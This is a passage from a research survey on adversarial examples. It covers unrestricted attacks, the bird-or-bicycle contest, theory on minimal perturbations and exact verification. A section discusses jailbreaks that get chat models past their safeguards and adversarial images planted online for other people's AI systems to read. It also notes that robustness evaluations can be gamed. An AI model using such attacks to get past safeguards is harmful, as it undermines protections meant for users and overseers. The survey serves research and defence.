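People have to check the images because the generator can make mistakes too. It might produce an image meant to be a 3 that looks like an 8, and the target model would then be right to call it an 8.

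Song and colleagues report that their images got past both adversarial training and certified defences on handwritten digits, house numbers and celebrity faces. The certificates remain valid because each covers only a ball around a particular input, and the generated images can lie outside every ball the defenders checked.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In September 2018, a group from Google Brain and OpenAI tried to turn the broad definition into a public test. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle. In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) mentioned new photographs, 3D renderings, edited composites and the output of generative models as possible entries.

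Brown and colleagues wanted a task that people find easy, that models can do perfectly on ordinary images, and that nobody could solve without machine learning. Deciding whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle met these conditions. A model could answer "bird", answer "bicycle" or abstain on each image. To stop models from always abstaining, the rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images.

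At least three people would judge each submitted image, and all of them had to be sure that it showed one of the two classes and not the other. The object also had to fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and be real or look real, so a toy bird wouldn't count. If the image met these conditions and the model gave the wrong answer, the attacker won.

Defenders had to publish their code and trained models. Half the prize money was to go to the first defence that survived 90 days without a confident mistake, and the rest to successful attackers.

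The organisers also calculated what share of all possible images a norm-bounded test covers. They considered images of 229 by 229 pixels with 256 possible values per pixel, and a budget of 16 brightness steps, which lets each pixel take about an eighth of its possible values. For 52,441 pixels and 40,152 test images, the formula gives a share of less than one in 10⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰. (The paper prints one in 10⁴⁴⁹⁴, which doesn't follow from its formula.) But nearly all possible images are meaningless static, which the contest would also reject. The more important figure is the share of recognisable birds and bicycles that differ from every test image by more than the budget, and nobody knows how to count those.

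Before the contest proper, the organisers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks. One used ℓ∞ perturbations, one used ℓ2 perturbations and one used rotations and shifts. The *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* project page lists these results, with each model abstaining on 20% of the images:

| Model | Unaltered images | Rotations and shifts | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
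| Baseline trained on extra bird and bicycle images | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR adversarial training, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both baselines were almost perfect on unaltered images but almost always failed against pixel changes. Fifteen months after the announcement, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted the model with the perfect score. According to a notice from April 2020, the organisers were checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, the project's code last changed in September 2020, and the notice was still up as of July 2024. The project page has results only for the warm-up.

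The contest has therefore provided little evidence about unrestricted attacks. A perfect score in the warm-up is also weak evidence that a model is secure. Brown and colleagues stopped both pixel attacks by adding random noise to each image and rounding the model's output to 0 or 1, which disrupted the attacks' search but left the adversarial examples in place.

### The costs of dropping the distance

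Without a distance limit, people have to judge every image. With three judges per image, testing one attack on the 10,000 images in CIFAR-10's test set would take 30,000 judgements, and researchers would need new ones for every new attack or model. AutoAttack needs no human judgements because it uses a distance limit. The contest's organisers planned to limit each team to ten images a day and to let defenders appeal against the judges' decisions.

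Requiring agreement also restricts the test to easy tasks. People can tell a bird from a bicycle, but many would struggle with some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Goodfellow gives the example of the dhole, a wild dog that few people would recognise.

Progress is also harder to measure. Under the contest's rules, one confident mistake breaks a defence, whether the attacker found it in a minute or after two months of work. Minimal-distortion attacks, by contrast, can show that one model is better than another even if an attacker can fool both, because one may take twice as much distortion to fool.

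Automatic scoring has often been wrong too. Gilmer and colleagues cite three papers that together showed that 18 defences were weaker than their developers had reported, and most of this work used norm bounds. But researchers could settle those disputes by running a better attack, without asking anyone what a picture showed.

*An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post about Gilmer and colleagues' paper, describes a compromise they suggest, which is to list changes that are known to preserve content, such as rotating an image or drawing a line across it. Developers would train a model on some of these changes and test it on the others. A computer can score that test without a pixel distance or a panel of judges, because the correct label is known in advance. But the test would miss errors from changes that nobody thought to list.

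The argument that resisting small perturbations is a minimum requirement still holds under the broad definition. An attacker who may submit any input may submit a slightly altered photograph, so a model that fails on such photographs is insecure against that attacker. A model that resists small perturbations can still fail on other inputs, as the MNIST network did on rotated digits.

Catherine Olsson, one of the contest's organisers, makes a similar argument in her essay *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019). She describes small-perturbation examples as a proof of concept that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on its classifier never making an obvious mistake. This is a claim about what models can do, so it holds whether or not any criminal would use such an attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives another reason to study these examples.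 A model can beat people on ordinary images and still do no better than random guessing on slightly altered ones, so robustness measures a kind of progress that accuracy misses.

Members of the discussion forum LessWrong have asked whether researchers have these reasons in mind. Commenting on *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, Olsson's post about her essay, one reader says that many papers on imperceptible changes never explain why they study them. The reader suggests that researchers may know they are working on a research problem but present it as a practical threat to get their papers accepted.

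Another post on the forum, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, speculates that these attacks are popular because a short equation defines them, they require no knowledge of any particular application, and it is funny to see a machine make an absurd mistake. The first two reasons are much the same as the advantages Goodfellow claims for the toy game. They justify starting with an easy problem if its solutions carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues found that the best solutions mostly had not carried over, and the results for rotations support that finding.

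### Language models

Researchers have no agreed measure of distance for text. Counting changed words doesn't work well, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word without changing the meaning.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the lack of a bound as one of several obstacles to progress. Their position paper, first titled *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, appeared at a 2026 conference under the blunter title *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

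They trace the difference between images and text to what counts as a mistake. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the image. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog and the model answers "dog", the model is correct, so researchers need a rule to ensure that the picture still shows a cat. Much of the research on chat models concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. Developers want the model never to produce such content, whatever the input. The attacker therefore has no original text to stay close to, and researchers almost always allow any input.

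Without a norm constraint, there is no common perturbation budget at which to compare two models. It is also unclear which inputs should count as attacks. If a user types a harmful sentence and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful, but the user has learned nothing new and the exchange shows no interesting weakness in the model.

Deciding whether an attack has succeeded also takes judgement. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, people had to judge only the input, but with a chat model someone has to decide whether the output is harmful, and harm has no formal definition. Researchers often leave this decision to another language model, which is less reliable than a person and which an attacker may also be able to fool. Searching for the worst case is also harder with text. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find failures that automatic searches miss, whereas automatic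 searches do better than experts on image classifiers.

They also discuss several objections to their position. One is that the field has moved on from a toy problem to the real one. Researchers could define an ε for text, such as a limit on how much of a sentence an attacker may change, but they have mostly chosen to study attackers without such limits. Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than misclassifications, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs rather than answer every input correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that the same harmful knowledge can take many forms, so it is hard to define what the model must never produce.

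Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average but think worst-case security has barely improved. Their own argument makes that claim hard to establish, because without an agreed set of attacks there is no agreed worst case to measure.

They want authors to state whether a paper is about a real vulnerability or about scientific understanding. A demonstration that a deployed model produces dangerous content can be valuable without a precise definition of harm. For scientific work, they recommend narrow, formal problems like ℓp robustness. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote this paper and also helped organise the contest without bounds. The two positions are compatible because the contest had narrow rules of its own, with a two-class task and a panel of judges in place of a distance limit.

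Many language models now accept images as well as text. Changes to pixels can be measured, so researchers have gone back to limiting their size with an ε. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses an ℓ∞ bound for the usual reason, that the change should be invisible.

The size of the perturbation matters more for some of these models than for others. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports how often attackers obtained a chosen wrong output at several perturbation budgets. Larger budgets generally raised the success rate, which passed 45% for Granite-Vision-3.2-2B but stayed at about 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget. *Chain of Attack* (2024) also found that larger budgets made attacks more successful but lowered image quality, and it recommends a budget of about 8 as a compromise.

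These results compare small budgets with larger ones, so they don't measure how much an attacker would gain if the limit were removed. The low success rate on Phi-3.5-Vision might mean that the model is robust or that the attack doesn't suit it.

Whether an image needs to look unaltered depends on who will see it. A user who uploads an image to get around a model's safeguards has nobody to hide it from, so it can be pure noise. Someone who posts an image online, hoping that other people's AI systems will read it, may want it to look ordinary. But any ordinary-looking image will do, because viewers won't have an original to compare it with. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, the first attacker is unconstrained and the second needs only a non-suspicious input, so neither has to keep the image within 8/255 of an original.

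## Whether a search without a bound ends near the original

An attacker who starts at an ordinary photograph and follows the gradient towards an error may end up close to the photograph, even with no limit or penalty on distance. Most minimal-distortion attacks can't show how far this search goes, because they limit or penalise the distance as they run.

### A linear example with 150,528 coordinates

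A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet models, has 150,528 coordinates. Suppose a linear model chooses between two classes, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the correct class leads by 5. The weights have an ℓ2 length of 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.88, and their absolute values add up to about 1,505. The formula for a straight boundary then gives these distances:

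ℓ2: 5 / 3.88 ≈ 1.29

ℓ∞: 5 / 1,505 ≈ 0.0033, or 0.85/255

One perturbation achieves both, because all the weights have the same size. It changes every coordinate by less than one brightness step. Two ImageNet photographs of this size are typically about 130 apart in ℓ2, according to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum post about adversarial training. The search moves the image about 1% of that distance.

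A search without a bound stays close to the original because the gradient is the direction in which the score changes fastest per unit of ℓ2 distance. A random perturbation of length 1.29 would typically shift the score by only about 0.013. A random perturbation would typically need a length of about 500 to close the score gap, and no valid perturbation of this image can be longer than 388.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes adversarial examples to this effect of dimension. Each extra coordinate lets the attacker add another small change without increasing the largest one. With the same weights and gap but only 3,072 coordinates, the boundary would be 9.0 away in ℓ2 and 0.16 (about 41/255) away in ℓ∞.

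That comparison depends on the weights not shrinking as the image grows. Suppose instead that someone enlarges the image by replacing each pixel with a block of four copies, and divides each weight by four. The score and the ℓ∞ distance stay the same. The ℓ2 distance doubles, but so does the ℓ2 distance between any two images. More coordinates therefore don't make a model easier to fool unless the total weight grows with them.

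### How far the search goes after the first error

In the linear example, the distance depends heavily on when the attacker stops:

| The attacker stops when | Score change needed | ℓ2 distance | Change to each coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| the answer changes | 5 | 1.29 | 0.85/255 |
| the wrong class has a probability of 95% | 7.9 | 2.05 | 1.3/255 |
| the wrong class has a probability of 99.99% | 14.2 | 3.66 | 2.4/255 |
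| the wrong class leads by 50 | 55 | 14.2 | 9.3/255 |

On the same model and with no bound, a search for the first error ends well within the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, while a search for a lead of 50 ends at more than twice that budget. If the attacker never stops, every pixel eventually reaches 0 or 1. For an image whose values are spread evenly over that range, the result would be at an L2 distance of about 224 from the original.

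Even without a stopping rule, the choice of loss can keep the search close to the original. Suppose each step is 0.01 times the gradient and pixel values have no limits. If the attacker lowers the loss for the wrong class, the image crosses the boundary after about 40 steps. The gradient then shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer, so after a million steps the image is only about 4.4 from the original.

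If the attacker instead raises the loss for the correct class, the search starts slowly and takes about 1,000 steps to reach the boundary. After that, the gradient approaches its full size and stays there, so another 1,000 steps move the image to a distance of about 40.

The step size matters too. A single fast gradient sign step of 8/255 moves this image by 12.2 in ℓ2, more than nine times the necessary distance. Small steps can also limit the search even when no constraint is stated. As *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) points out, an attack that takes N steps will stay within an ℓ∞ budget of ε if each step is ε/N. For example, ten steps of 0.8/255 can't change any coordinate by more than 8/255.

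### Theorems about random networks

Deep networks aren't linear, but several theorems establish similar behaviour for networks with random weights. The linear case shows where their distances come from. If the weights w are random, their direction is nearly perpendicular to any given image x, so the score is usually only about ‖w‖·‖x‖/√d in size. Dividing by ‖w‖ gives a distance to the boundary of about

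‖x‖ / √d

This is 3.6% of the image's own ℓ2 length for 784 coordinates, 1.8% for 3,072 and 0.26% for 150,528.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) extended this to deep networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The theorem concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, and it requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before.

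Later papers relaxed that condition and showed that a single gradient step of the right length is enough. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) covered networks with two layers. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri) covered deeper ones. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extended the result to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image.

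| Theorem | Random networks covered | Main conditions | Search | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU | Fixed depth; each layer much narrower than the last | Gradient flow | About ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU or smooth units | Width less than exponential in d | One step | About ‖x‖/√d |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | Fixed depth; no layer extremely narrow compared with the widest | One step | At most a constant times ‖x‖/√d |
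| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth units | Fixed depth; width doesn't grow too much between layers | One step | At most a constant times ‖x‖/√d, if most pixels aren't near zero |

All four results hold for most choices of random weights. For two-layer networks with a wider range of activation functions, *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that the distance becomes negligible relative to the image's length as the dimension and the width grow.

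The proofs have to show that the gradient doesn't become too small before the search reaches the boundary. Daniely and Mehalel show that, with high probability, the output is at most some constant a, the gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The output therefore falls along the gradient's path at a rate of at least 2C/3, so over a distance of 2a/C it falls by at least 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign. For example, if a = 5 and C = 2, a path of length 5 lowers the output by at least about 6.7, from a starting value of at most 5.

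The depth has to stay fixed in Bartlett and colleagues' theorem because the constant that multiplies ‖x‖/√d grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the guarantee is weak for a very deep network. They also prove that a random ReLU network has almost the same output everywhere if its depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, which leaves no nearby errors to find.

### What is proved for trained networks

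Training changes the weights, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear around each input. Daniely and Schacham prove a more general theorem that doesn't require random weights. It applies to any ReLU network of fixed depth in which

- no layer stretches its input too much;
- any sizeable fraction of a layer's inputs is enough to move its output in every direction;
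- enough units are clearly active on the image, and the final output isn't too large.

A trained network that met these conditions would have errors at about the same distance, and gradient flow would find them. But Daniely and Schacham establish the conditions only for random weights.

For trained networks, they ran a small experiment instead. They scaled MNIST images to an ℓ2 length of 28 and trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones. Gradient descent from 1,000 images found an error within "a few units" for most of them. The simplest estimate of the distance, ‖x‖/√d, is 1 here, so the errors were farther away than that but still close compared with the length of the images.

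Other theorems cover trained networks but give a weaker kind of closeness or depend on unrealistic data. Fawzi and others proved that if inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, ball or cube, most of them lie close to another class under any classifier that gives each class a fair share of the space. Photographs aren't spread evenly. Daniely and Schacham add that people classify images without this weakness, so the cases that matter are those where a robust classifier exists.

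An earlier theorem by Adi Shamir and others shows that, under mild conditions on the weights, changing a few coordinates can change a ReLU network's answer. The theorem doesn't limit how much each coordinate changes. Suppose a linear model has 784 weights, each at most 1/28 in absolute value, and gives an input a score of at least 1. An attacker who changes only one coordinate must change it by at least 28 to reach the boundary. If valid values run from −1 to 1, the result is not a valid image, even though it is close to the original in ℓ0.

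The theorem behind MALT also covers trained networks, but only two-layer ones with unusually simple training data.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, reject the dimension argument. They attribute adversarial examples to a boundary that lies close to the data, whatever the number of coordinates. For a linear classifier, they compare the boundary with that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average image. If θ is the angle between the two boundaries and the classes are equally large, then

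average distance to the boundary = ½ × (distance between the class averages) × cos θ

This average counts misclassified images as negative distances. If the class averages are 10 apart, the average distance is 5 when θ is 0°, 0.87 at 80° and 0.087 at 89°. A strongly tilted boundary can still separate the training images, because it tilts along directions in which those images hardly vary. An attacker can also move an image along those directions, where the score changes quickly.

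Tanay and Griffin suggest that boundaries tilt when a model fits noisy training images too closely. If so, L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared weights, should reduce the tilt. They trained linear classifiers on every pair of MNIST digits, using 81 penalty strengths for each pair. As the penalty weakened, the boundary tilted towards directions of low variance and its distance from the images shrank. Very strong penalties gave the largest distances but more errors on ordinary digits. Szegedy and colleagues had seen the same trade-off in their three linear classifiers.

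Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, then tilted boundaries on purpose. Suppose the images don't vary at all in a direction u of length 1. Adding k·u to the weights w then leaves every image's score unchanged. If w has length 1 and is perpendicular to u, the new weights have length √(1 + k²), so for an image with a score of 5, the distance to the boundary falls from 5 to 0.50 at k = 10 and to 0.05 at k = 100. Tanay and colleagues did this to a classifier that separates 3s from 7s, using a direction of very low variance, and its error rate stayed at 2.0% as k rose to 100.

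They also tilted the first layer of a four-layer network trained on photographs of house numbers, and attacked it with almost exactly the search in question:

1. Start at the original image.
2. Take a step of fixed length along the gradient of the target class's probability.
3. Clip the pixels to their valid range.
4. Stop when that probability reaches 0.95.

The attack has no budget and no distance penalty. Over 1,000 test images, the median ℓ2 distance between the original image and the search's endpoint was 1.5 for the original network and 0.067 for the tilted one. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 coordinates, these distances are about 7/255 and 0.3/255 per coordinate. Both networks classified 92.0% of unaltered test images correctly, so two models with the same accuracy can differ by a factor of 22 in how far from the image an unbounded search ends.

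The experiment proves that tilting a boundary can produce errors very close to the original image, but not that ordinary training tilts boundaries so strongly. Tanay and colleagues had trained the original network with an L2 penalty. It was fairly robust, and some of its adversarial examples looked like digits of the target class, which fits the tilting account.

Other evidence counts against overfitting as the cause. Dropout, a common method for reducing overfitting, didn't significantly reduce the vulnerability of the networks in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A penalty on the first layer's weights either prevented the network from fitting the training data or brought no benefit. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that adversarial examples often fool several models, which would be surprising if each model's errors came from chance differences in its training. However,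 different models may tilt along the same low-variance directions because they learn from similar images.

### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes a related account for deep networks. It starts from the common view that natural images lie near a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. In this account, training first pulls the decision boundary towards the surface, then forms shallow dimples in the boundary so that it passes just below the training images of one class and just above those of the other. The nearest error is then a short distance off the surface, in a direction that doesn't lead towards real images of the other class.

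The model predicts that adversarial perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the surface. To test this, Shamir and colleagues divided the length of each perturbation by the length of the part that runs along the surface. For a surface with k dimensions in a space of n dimensions, a random perturbation has a ratio of about √(n/k).

They first made artificial images from 128 hidden numbers, so they knew the surface exactly. A random direction would have had a ratio of 4.9, but the measured ratios were 32.8 and 18.1 for two curved surfaces. For a flat surface the ratio was 1.0, which means the perturbations stayed within it. These results support the model for curved surfaces.

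For real images they had to estimate the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They also compared an ordinary PGD search with one that could move only along the estimated surface.

| Data set | Length ratio of adversarial perturbations | Ratio expected for a random direction | Increase in distance when the search stays on the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
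| MNIST | 3.68 | 7 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 5.5 | 6.48 | 5.7 times |

On MNIST and ImageNet, the perturbations were less perpendicular to the surface than a random direction, and on CIFAR-10 they were only slightly more perpendicular. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier can classify it. They also say that the autoencoder may overestimate k, which would make the measured ratio too low. But a smaller k would also raise the ratio for a random direction.

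The longer distances along the surface add little independent support for the dimpled manifold. If a model is roughly linear near an image, restricting the search to the surface should multiply the distance by the length ratio, and the first and last columns nearly match. A model whose gradient pointed in a random direction would give similar results. The real-image data therefore fit the dimpled manifold but don't distinguish it from the simpler explanation that almost every direction in a large space leads away from natural images.

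After each pass through the CIFAR-10 training data, they also followed the adversarial direction from 100 images until the classifier's answer changed. The average distance fell during the first passes and then stayed roughly the same, as the model predicts.

### Searches that end far from any natural image

In 2014, Nguyen and others produced "fooling images", pictures that people can't recognise but that a network assigns to a class with 99.99% confidence. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* (2014) gives the example of white noise that the network labels a lion. Nguyen and others made some of the images with evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter images and keep the most successful ones, and others with gradient ascent.

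These images show that a network can be very confident far from anything natural, so low confidence won't necessarily keep a continuing search near natural images. They don't show that a search from a photograph has to go that far, because a search that starts and ends at noise may have moved only a short distance. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2022) does start from ordinary images and uses gradient descent to make them unrecognisable while the model keeps its original answer. The attack aims for a large change, so its distances can't show where a search for the first error would end.

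Class visualisation, which uses gradients to create an image that a network scores highly for some class, also shows what happens without a stopping rule. *Adversarial examples*, from the ML Compiled study notes, describes it as almost the same procedure as an adversarial attack, except that the result must also look natural. Researchers need this requirement because a high score alone doesn't make an image look natural.

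For some models, the nearest confident error is far from the original even when an uncertain one is close. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* describes shallow RBF networks, which are confident in a class only near a learned centre point. The fast gradient sign method gave one such network an error rate of 55.4% on MNIST, but the network had low confidence in its wrong answers. A search that stops at the first error could end close to the original on this model, while a search for 95% confidence in a wrong class would have to go near that class's centre.

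Adversarially trained models provide clearer evidence that an unbounded search doesn't always end near the original. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance Carlini and Wagner's attack needed was about five times as large for such a model as for an ordinary one. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reports that PGD had little success against Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model until the ℓ2 budget reached about 4, though a different attack might find closer errors. The post also describes experiments by Gaziv and others, who attacked adversarially trained ImageNet models with perturbations of up to 30 in ℓ2. These perturbations changed what people saw as well as the models' classifications.

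A larger budget doesn't prove that the nearest error is equally far away. But a model trained to resist small perturbations has a smaller slope relative to its score gap, so the search has to go farther. Such a model can still be nearly linear. Bartlett and colleagues cite work by Qin and others that made networks robust while keeping them nearly linear around each image.

### Direct measurements and what decides the distance

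The house-number experiment comes closest to measuring an unbounded search directly, but it required 95% confidence instead of stopping at the first error. DeepFool provides another measurement, though it jumps to the estimated boundary instead of taking small steps. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, it ended near the original, at a median ℓ2 distance of 0.26, compared with 3.61 between the closest photographs of different classes. That was still nearly three times SuperDeepFool's median distance, so DeepFool went well past the nearest error.

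In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) attacked a model that detects tumours in tissue images. They ran PGD until the label changed with enough confidence or the attack reached a maximum number of steps, and they note that this stopping rule implicitly limits the perturbation. They also ran the attack without an explicit constraint but give no separate distances for it. With an ℓ∞ constraint, every attack succeeded even when no pixel value could change by more than 0.5, which they describe as the smallest change that alters a stored value. An unconstrained search on that model would therefore probably have ended near the original image if its steps were small.

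A search with small steps usually ends close to the original if it starts from a natural image that an ordinarily trained model classifies correctly and stops at the first error. This conclusion combines separate results, because no study seems to have run the same unbounded search on a range of current models while changing one factor at a time. The most direct measurements date from 2015 to 2021, and Daniely and Mehalel's 2026 theorem concerns networks before training.

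The score gap and slope at the starting point determine how far away the boundary appears. The model matters at least as much as the starting point, as the factor of 22 between two equally accurate networks shows. Step size limits how precisely the attacker can stop, and a search that continues after the first error can move much farther from the original without any change to the model. A reader therefore needs to know the starting point, loss, step size, number of steps and stopping rule to interpret a result from an "unconstrained" attack.

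## How close attacks come to the true minimum

Because an attack's distance is only an upper bound on the true minimum, a large distance can mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. Scionis and colleagues raise the same problem with high robust accuracy under AutoAttack. To tell which is true, researchers need the exact minimum, a proof that no error exists within some smaller distance, or at least the results of other attacks.

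### Why the exact minimum is hard to find

Suppose an image has only two pixels, which an attacker changes by a and b, and a network with two ReLU units has the margin

0.1 − ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b)

Each unit is either on, when it outputs its input, or off, when it outputs zero. Once we fix which units are on, the margin is linear and the problem is easy. If neither pixel may change by more than r, the four cases are:

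| First unit | Second unit | Sum of the outputs | Largest possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2a | 2r |
| On | Off | a + b | 2r |
| Off | On | a − b | 2r |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

The attacker needs a sum of 0.1, so the minimal ℓ∞ distortion is exactly 0.05. Two units give four cases, but n units can give 2ⁿ, which is about 5 × 10²¹ for 72 units.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that questions of this kind about ReLU networks are NP-complete. Their proof turns a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit can check the condition "p or q or r":

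y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. The network computes "not r" as 1 − r and adds up the results for all the conditions. Some input makes the total equal the number of conditions exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A fast method that worked for every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which nobody knows how to do. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

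Even approximating the minimal distortion can be hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless NP-complete problems have efficient solutions, no efficient algorithm can always come within a factor of about ln n of the minimal ℓ1 distortion, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons that factor is about 9. All these results concern the worst case, so the problem may be much easier for a particular trained network.

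### How exact solvers work

Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It treats the input and output of each ReLU unit as separate variables that may temporarily violate the ReLU rule. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when repeated repairs fail. For a given radius, the solver either finds an error or proves that there is none. A binary search over the radius then gives the minimal distortion to any precision.

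Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, instead give the whole problem to a general-purpose solver that handles linear constraints and whole-number variables together. Suppose a unit's input z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output y then has to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·s, y ≤ z − l(1 − s)

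where s is a switch that can be only 0 or 1. When s is 1, the constraints force y to equal z, and when s is 0, they force y to be zero. The solver minimises the distance over the pixels and switches at once.

Within a small ball around an image, most ReLU units stay either on or off, so the solver needs no on/off variable for them. On one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLU units, an average of 121 could change state within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture had 546 such units and took 136 seconds.

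This saving depends on having a radius. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) reports that finding the smallest ℓ1 perturbation, with no limit on the input, was considerably harder than finding the worst perturbation within a given radius, and was manageable only for the smaller MNIST networks.

### Measuring an attack against the true minimum

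Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex to check Carlini and Wagner's attack. They trained an MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden units, which reached 97% accuracy, and made a second version by adversarial training. For each of ten images, they targeted all nine wrong digits, which made 90 searches per network and distance metric. Each search started from the attack's result and narrowed the gap between the largest radius proved safe and the closest known adversarial example to less than 0.001.

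| Network and distance | Searches completed | Attack's average distance | Average true minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

For the ordinary network in ℓ1, only six searches finished. The last column doesn't match the ratio of the two averages, probably because it averages the percentages from individual searches. On the ordinary network, the attack's average ℓ∞ distance was 0.063 over all 90 searches, higher than over the completed ones, so Reluplex mostly finished on adversarial examples closer to the original input.

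In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's distance. Gradient descent had started by moving away from the nearest error and settled in a worse local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues began with a small step towards the nearest error, the descent found it, but random steps at the start didn't help much. They say their results support Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that gradient attacks find nearly the best points available. The averages support it, but the large misses count against it, especially because random restarts are the usual remedy.

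The paper tested adversarial training by comparing the 35 ℓ∞ searches that finished on both the original network and the adversarially trained one. The average true minimum distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The paper describes this as an improvement "by an average of 423%", but 423% is the ratio, not the increase. The result holds against any future attack, but only for those images, targets and networks. In seven of the 35 cases, adversarial training reduced the minimum distance, by 12.8% on average.

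The attack alone would have led to almost the same conclusion. Its average distance on those 35 cases rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. An attack that overshoots can still give a fair comparison of two models, provided it doesn't overshoot by a much larger proportion on one of them.

Exact solvers can also count the errors that a fixed-budget attack misses. Tjeng and colleagues did this for four MNIST networks with the same architecture, each trained to be provably robust at a different ℓ∞ budget:

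| Budget | Error on unaltered images | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% |

PGD missed 11% of the vulnerable images at a budget of 0.1 and 43% at 0.4, not counting images that each network already got wrong. It failed most often when the nearest error was only just inside the budget. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a developer could exploit this by training a network so that its nearest errors lie just inside the budget, which would make it look robust under PGD when it is not.

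### Certified radii and a bracket for one image

When an exact search takes too long, researchers can look for a certified radius, a distance within which they can prove that no error exists. This radius is a lower bound on the minimal distortion, while the distance an attack finds is an upper bound.

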